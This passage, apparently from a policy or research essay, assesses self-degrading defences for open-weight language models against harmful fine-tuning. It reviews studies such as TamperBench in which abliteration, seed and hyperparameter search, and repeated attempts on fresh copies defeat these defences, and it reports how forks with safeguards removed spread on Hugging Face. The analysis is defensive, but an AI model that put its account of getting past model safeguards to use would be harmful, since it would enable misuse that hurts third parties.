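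All five then worked on a re-test. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, examined TAR and RepNoise. Zloczower and colleagues summarise it as showing that small changes to the attack were enough to overturn the original conclusions. These changes included a different training program, learning-rate schedule, prompt format, dataset or random seed, the number that determines chance details such as the order of the training examples.

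It is fair to reject a defence that fails with one random seed, even if it survives with another, because an attacker can try several seeds and keep the best result, using only more computing time. If a defence survives nine attempts in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built this persistence into a standard test. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences. For nearly every combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam.

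That condition makes TamperBench especially useful for judging self-degrading models, because a collapsed model doesn't count as a success for the attacker. Without it, the tests would have been misleading, since full fine-tuning cut the exam score of the ordinary Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18% when Hossain and colleagues looked only for the most harmful result. A careless attacker can make an undefended model collapse too, so a collapse alone doesn't show that a defence caused it.

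For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 and left the exam score mostly intact. The TAR model did slightly better than the undefended one in the worst case, by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with 45% without TAR. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but when Hossain and colleagues allowed for this, TAR's score rose only to 24%.

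They also applied seven defences, including SDD, to three models they chose. On two of these, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the SDD version's average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's, which was 0.85 for Llama. So SDD failed in two separate studies. In this one, the attacked models also kept at least 90% of their exam scores, so the attacker got a compliant model that still worked, which SDD was supposed to prevent.

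Hossain and colleagues used the settings from SDD's original paper without adjusting them for the new models, which may have put SDD at a disadvantage. But adjusting the settings of two other defences did little against full-strength attacks. It helped more against a weaker attack, which had at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Under that attack, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore stop someone who makes a brief, low-effort attempt, or a firm whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident.

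TamperBench does not include CTRAP or SEAM, and it mostly covers models with up to eight billion parameters. In a few trials on ordinary models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the attacks worked about as well as on the smaller models, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a comparison from Casper and colleagues' review of open-weight models. Papers that introduce defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last several hundred steps.

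At least one newer defence may do better. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which strengthens the simulated attacks that a developer uses in training. The paper reports that PATCHER keeps its lead over other defences as the number of harmful training steps grows, and that training for longer on a fixed dataset doesn't easily break the defence. Harmfulness could still rise under all the defences, including PATCHER, while that lead holds. PATCHER's inventors also ran these tests themselves, and TAR's reputation likewise began with its inventors' own tests.

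### What a delay is worth

A defence that attackers can eventually overcome with more training may still deter some of them if it makes an attack expensive enough. An attacker who has no better alternative, and who would lose nothing beyond the cost of trying if the attempt failed, should go ahead when the chance of success, p, is greater than c/V, where c is the cost of trying and V is the value of a successful attack.

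Suppose an attack on an undefended model costs 1, and a defence makes it take ten times as long, so c rises to 10. Someone who values the harmful model at 10 would need to be certain of success to break even, and would probably not try. Someone who values it at 100 would need a better than 10% chance of success, up from 1%. For a state that values it at 10,000, the required chance rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, which would hardly affect its decision.

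Delay therefore deters the least motivated attackers. But in most of the 72 attacks, harmfulness rose at about the same stage with a defence as without one, so defences often increased the effort required by far less than tenfold. An attacker who makes that effort can also share the finished model with everyone else.

### Restoring a ruined model

Once a model has collapsed, repairing it seems to be difficult. Wang and colleagues tried to repair a SEAM version of Llama-2-7B after a strong attack had reduced its capability score to 24.5, about what random guessing would produce. They trained it on 10,000 examples, repeating the full set fifty times. They tried this with harmless instructions from Alpaca, with harmful material from BeaverTails, and with equal amounts of both.

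| Model | Capability | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B | 51.6 | 5.0 |
| Ruined model | 24.5 | 0.0 |
| Repaired with harmless data | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| Repaired with harmful data | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| Repaired with both | 25.8 | 0.1 |

The best repair recovered 1.3 of the 27.1 points the model had lost, or about 5%. The repaired model's score was so close to random guessing that the gain may not be a real improvement.

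The paper says a repair takes about 50 times as much compute as the attack, but its settings imply more. The attack processed 1,000 examples once, while each repair processed 10,000 examples fifty times, or 500,000 in all, which is 500 times as many. On either figure, the attacker would have used far more compute on the repair than on the attack and gained almost nothing.

This test shows that the damage was not superficial. SEAM's collapse seems to destroy something that training on 10,000 ordinary questions and answers can't restore. If the model had kept its knowledge and only picked up a habit of writing gibberish, that training would probably have taught it to reply normally again. Refusal training is superficial in that sense, which is why a short attack can remove it from an undefended model.

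Wang and colleagues also suggest that a full repair might take as many resources as training a new model from scratch. Their test can't show this, because a failed repair doesn't reveal how much a successful one would take. They tried only one learning rate on one ruined model. The 10,000 examples were also a tiny amount of text compared with a language model's original training data, and a much larger and more varied collection might work better. They also didn't try resetting only the most damaged parts of the model, which Henderson and colleagues had thought might work against their own defence.

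A partly damaged model might also be easier to repair. After a slightly weaker attack, the SEAM model still had a capability score of 39.3, so an attacker would have more to build on. In Russinovich's tests of Fool's Gold, the attacked model stayed fluent, and further training restored some correct details when the new data contained them.

An attacker who kept the original download can delete the ruined model and start again. Repair matters most to someone who has only the ruined copy, or whose copy also contained weeks of other work.

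## Intact copies, unprotected versions and rival models

An attacker who ruins one copy of the model can start again from the original download, having lost only the time and computing power spent on the failed attempt. A defence that stops most attempts may therefore stop very few attackers, because they can keep trying until one attempt works.

### Trying again with a fresh copy

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model that is both harmful and useful is worth 100 to the attacker. Each attempt costs 1 and has a 5% chance of success, and failure costs nothing more. A single attempt is then worth 5 − 1 = 4 on average. An attacker who keeps trying until an attempt works needs 1/p = 20 attempts on average, where p is the chance of success. Those cost 20 in total, so the attacker gains 80 on average.

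This defence stops 95% of attempts. But 64% of attackers willing to make 20 attempts succeed at least once, as do 95% of those willing to make 59.

If each failure also costs the attacker L, the average gain from continuing until success is

V − c/p − L(1 − p)/p

because every attempt except the last one fails. The table keeps the 5% chance and the basic cost of 1, and changes only what else the attacker has to pay.

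| Extra cost to the attacker | Average gain from one attempt | Average gain from trying until one works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 80 |
| 10 to check each result | −6 | −120 |
| 60 lost with each failure | −53 | −1,060 |

SEAM and CTRAP fit the top row, since an attacker can see immediately that a copy has collapsed. Fool's Gold is closer to the middle row, because the attacker must check facts to know whether an attempt has worked. A bidder facing a poison pill is in the bottom row, because trying again only adds to the losses.

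Fresh copies never make an attack worthwhile if a single attempt loses money on average. They greatly increase the expected profit from an attack that is already worthwhile, which can cover the cost of getting started. For example, an attacker who first had to spend 10 learning to fine-tune would lose 6 on average if limited to one attempt, but gain 70 if they could keep trying.

Real attempts are cheap. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning. At $50 each, twenty attempts would cost $1,000, plus the attacker's time.

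### When more copies don't help

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. When Wang and colleagues attacked SEAM's version of Llama-2-7B with ordinary harmful fine-tuning, they failed at all five learning rates. The same attacks would probably fail on a hundred more copies too. Abliteration, however, got past the defence without spare copies. If every method available to the attacker fails for the same reason, p is zero and spending money on extra copies doesn't help.

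Attackers usually don't know which situation they are in. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no attempt can work, and a 50% chance that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The first attempt then has a 5% chance of success, as before. But each failure makes it more likely that no attempt can work. After 21 failures, the next attempt has slightly less than a 1% chance of success, so a prize of 100 no longer justifies spending 1. An attacker who stops there gains about 30 on average instead of 80, and gets a working model about 45% of the time instead of almost always.

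So two defences that both stop 95% of first attempts can offer very different protection. To find out how much protection its defence offers, a developer needs to try many different methods of attack, since repeating one method mostly shows how much its results vary by chance.

If an attacker loses only the cost of trying, the developer has to rely on a low p or a high c. In this example, p has to be below 1%, as before, or c has to be above 5 if p stays at 5%.

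### Assets that an attacker cannot copy

A bidder can't practise on a duplicate of the company. After Selectica's exchange halved Trilogy's stake, Trilogy could have restored it only by buying the shares again from a board that had shown it would use its pill.

Some security hardware gives its owner the same advantage. A cryptographic module is a device, or part of one, that encrypts data and guards the secret keys needed to read it. NIST, the American standards agency, set the official rules for these modules in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), which states that the main goal of an effective security system is "to make the cost of any attack greater than ...". At the third of the standard's four security levels, according to the chipmaker AMD's *Physical Security*, a module should erase its unprotected keys and other secrets immediately when it detects tampering.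 At the fourth, it must detect tampering across the entire enclosure and also have protection against attackers who deliberately induce faults.

If a key exists only inside one module, the attacker gets one attempt. A defence that works 95% of the time then protects the key 95% of the time, even if the attacker loses nothing by failing. The same success rate on a downloadable model only delays a patient attacker, who can try again on another copy. An attacker could improve the odds by practising on identical modules bought from the manufacturer, but would eventually have to open the one that holds the key. The owner may need to keep a backup of the key somewhere safe, because otherwise a vandal could destroy access to the data just by opening the case.

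NIST designed its levels for a range of settings, from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location, and warns that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security. Published weights are always in an unprotected location. They can't be kept secret the way a key can, because they are published so that people can read and run them.

### Versions without the defence

An attacker doesn't need repeated attempts on the protected model if they can get a copy of the same model without the self-degrading training. Abliteration or a short round of harmful fine-tuning will remove that copy's refusals as easily as those of any other undefended model.

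Russinovich designed Fool's Gold for a model's first release, when the developer can keep the original private and publish only the defended version. He accepts that the defence would be worthless if the original were public, because an attacker could use the original instead, or compare the two sets of weights to see what the defensive training had changed.

A self-degrading defence cannot protect models that are already public. Russinovich's experiments used public models as stand-ins for unreleased ones, so releasing his defended versions now would protect nobody while the originals remain available. SEAM and CTRAP have the same limitation. A company's board, by contrast, can adopt a poison pill the day after a bidder appears, and every share is then subject to it.

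For a developer protecting a new model, keeping the original private is harder than paying for the training. Training Fool's Gold into Gemma-4-31B took about 30 hours, and a developer would need to do it only once per model. The original could leak, as Meta's first Llama model did, and the developer has to prevent that for as long as the model is worth stealing. A security company with a good reason to fine-tune on attack code might ask for the unprotected version, but each extra holder makes a leak more likely.

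Developers could also defeat their own defence by publishing related versions without it. Meta released Llama 2 both as a plain model and as a chat model with safety training. If only the chat model had a defence, an attacker could start from the plain one and teach it to answer questions. The developer would have to protect both, but SDD worked noticeably less well on the plain Llama-2-7B than on the chat version.

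### How one success spreads

An attacker who defeats a self-degrading model's defence can publish a fork, which is a separately modified version made from a copy of the model's weights. If the fork is harmful and still useful, other attackers can download it instead of defeating the defence themselves, and their chance of success rises to almost 100%.

People already share modified copies of ordinary models on a large scale. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models with safeguards removed among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads, although a few very popular models accounted for much of the total. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 pages offering such models. In its tests, unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and modified ones with 74.1%.

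10a Labs produced the most recent of these counts, finding more than 11,600 models and compressed copies for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026. The three totals can't be used to show a trend because the researchers used different search methods and definitions of the models. 10a Labs also counted Hugging Face pages rather than distinct sets of weights, and classified them with an AI model without measuring its accuracy.

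Its data are more useful for showing how forks spread. At least 1,055 accounts removed safeguards from models, and at least 1,011 repackaged the results, mostly by compressing them to run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the accounts that removed safeguards also repackaged models. One account, huihui-ai, published 192 models with safeguards removed, which other people turned into about 1,800 compressed copies. Someone who wants a model without safeguards therefore needs neither the skill to remove them nor the equipment to run a full-sized model.

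The copies also make removal difficult. An account called Triangle104 made 936 of the compressed copies. Hugging Face no longer carries its models, but 10a Labs reports that versions of them still circulate elsewhere, without saying how many. Repackaging is the most concentrated part of the process. Three accounts are responsible for 52% of the compressed copies, so action against them would do more than action against three original producers.

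These forks show how little protection a good self-degrading defence would offer once someone had defeated it. They came from ordinary models, so they don't show that anyone will. If 1,000 people try independently, and each has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds. The defence therefore has to withstand the most capable attacker who is willing to publish. A state or a criminal group might keep a working fork to itself.

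Plenty of other people would publish an unprotected version. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model with the safeguards removed, and other people made 73 repackaged copies. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a program that automates abliteration, because he objects to a few companies deciding what AI models may say. He told NPR that he was working to keep Heretic available even if sites such as Hugging Face removed the models people make with it.

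Heretic also shows why 1,000 people may not amount to 1,000 independent attempts. Before its release in late 2025, people published about 89 original models without safeguards a month. Over the following four and a half months, the average was about 338 a month, and by early 2026 Heretic accounted for 54% of new ones. If a new defence stopped Heretic, most of these people would fail at once, but an update to Heretic that got past the defence would let most of them succeed.

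Nobody would bother to repackage a model that had visibly collapsed, but people could unknowingly repackage one damaged by Fool's Gold, because its errors are hidden and the fork looks like a success. Triangle104 chose models by looking for words such as "uncensored" in their names and descriptions, a method that can't detect false answers. Bad forks would probably spread alongside repaired ones, making the supply less reliable for attackers and more dangerous for anyone who used it innocently.

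### When attackers switch to another model

Even a perfect defence protects only one model. Henderson and colleagues objected that misusers can get around restrictions on access by switching to an equally capable open model, and they can get around self-degrading training in the same way. Both measures work only if every developer able to train a comparable model agrees to them.

Suppose an attacker would gain 99 from an undefended version of the new model, after paying 1 to remove its refusals. A rival model would give the attacker 90. If the new model's defence is perfect, the attacker switches to the rival and still gets 90. The defence reduces the attacker's gain by only 9 because it mostly displaces the misuse to the rival instead of preventing it.

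A poison pill has worked if the bidder buys another company instead, so a board has no reason to mind this displacement. A developer that only wants to keep its own model out of the news might be equally satisfied if attackers switch to a competitor's model, but one that wants fewer people to suffer cyberattacks or fraud has gained almost nothing.

Raschka's measurements from early December 2026 give a rough idea of how much one developer could delay attackers by protecting its own model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 84 days ahead of Amazon Ergo, the best American one. If Moonshot AI had protected Kimi perfectly and no one had protected Ergo, attackers would have been set back by at most 84 days. The setback might have been smaller, since other Chinese models could have been closer to Kimi.

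Three months could still matter if the best model was the first that could help with a particular kind of attack, because the attacker would have no good alternative until a rival caught up. Russinovich describes Fool's Gold as a defence for new models or new levels of capability, and that is where displacement is least of a problem. Displacement is a much greater problem for small models. In the data from 10a Labs, 41% of entries had between three and eight billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card. There are many similar models of that size, so protecting one would make little difference.

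People who remove safeguards seem willing to change models. Chinese models made up 1% of new entries in the 10a Labs data in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then settled at a little under half. 10a Labs thinks the share rose because Alibaba's Qwen models had become widely available, rather than because people particularly wanted Chinese models. No defence caused the change, but it suggests that these people work with whatever is popular and easy to get.

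Not everyone would switch, though. About 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found use the Dolphin family of modified models, mainly because Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, makes Dolphin available with a single command. Many developers apparently choose models for convenience. Some casual misusers might likewise give up if the obvious model didn't work, even though a better search would find another.

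A developer that adopts a defence alone might lose customers to rival models and prevent little harm. SEAM made Llama 3 8B noticeably less capable before any attack, and honest users can switch models as easily as attackers can. If all the leading developers adopted similar defences, attackers would have fewer unprotected models to choose from, but each developer would be tempted to leave the defence out to attract the others' users.

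An attacker can even use a rival model to attack the protected one. In Russinovich's tests, another model's answers partly repaired Fool's Gold. An attacker could also put the same question to several modified models and take the most common answer, or use one model to check another's answers. Russinovich didn't test either of these approaches.

### When the provider keeps the weights

Companies can let customers fine-tune a model without giving them a copy. The customer uploads training data, the company trains the model on its own servers, and the customer sends requests to the fine-tuned model. The company can inspect the data, limit the training, test the finished model and watch how the customer uses it.

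Repeated attempts are then much less attractive. Suppose the company closes an attacker's account after each failure, and a new account costs 10. With the earlier figures, the average gain from trying until an attempt works falls from 80 to −110 (100 − 20 − 190). The attacker also can't publish a fork of the model or abliterate it, because abliteration requires editing the weights directly.

Self-degrading training suits this setting better in several ways. The company chooses the learning rate, as CTRAP assumes. Zloczower and colleagues note that Antibody, another defence in their survey, includes a stage that gives some examples more weight than others during the customer's training, which a developer can't do after publishing the weights.

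Mistakes are also easier to fix. If a hospital's medical data triggered the defence, the company could look at the data, train a clean version of the model on them and refund the hospital, much as a board can redeem its poison pill.

But the company has less need for the defence, since it can refuse to run a model that fails its safety tests. Self-degradation would mainly help as a backup when the company's checks fail, and would add little if they already catch nearly everything. Casper and colleagues describe detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem, and a defence like CTRAP responds to what the training does to the weights, however innocent the data look.

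Henderson and colleagues note that running such a service takes considerable resources, which many researchers lack. Casper and colleagues discuss compromises that give users part of a model, or a restricted copy. A developer could publish most of the layers and keep the rest on its server, although attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and every reply would require repeated communication with the server. It could also lock the model to approved hardware, making the model more like the module that guards a key, but users would need specialised equipment. Or it could publish the model in encrypted form and let only the developer prepare the inputs. Existing tools for this can handle tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. None of these options lets users run the full model independently, so Casper and colleagues treat them as possible steps before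 an open release.

A company that never plans to publish its weights might still want self-degrading training in case someone steals them. This only helps if the thief takes the defended version, so the company would need to guard any undefended copy more tightly than the one it runs for customers. Even then, the thief could make as many copies as any downloader and, if an attempt ruined one, try again on another.
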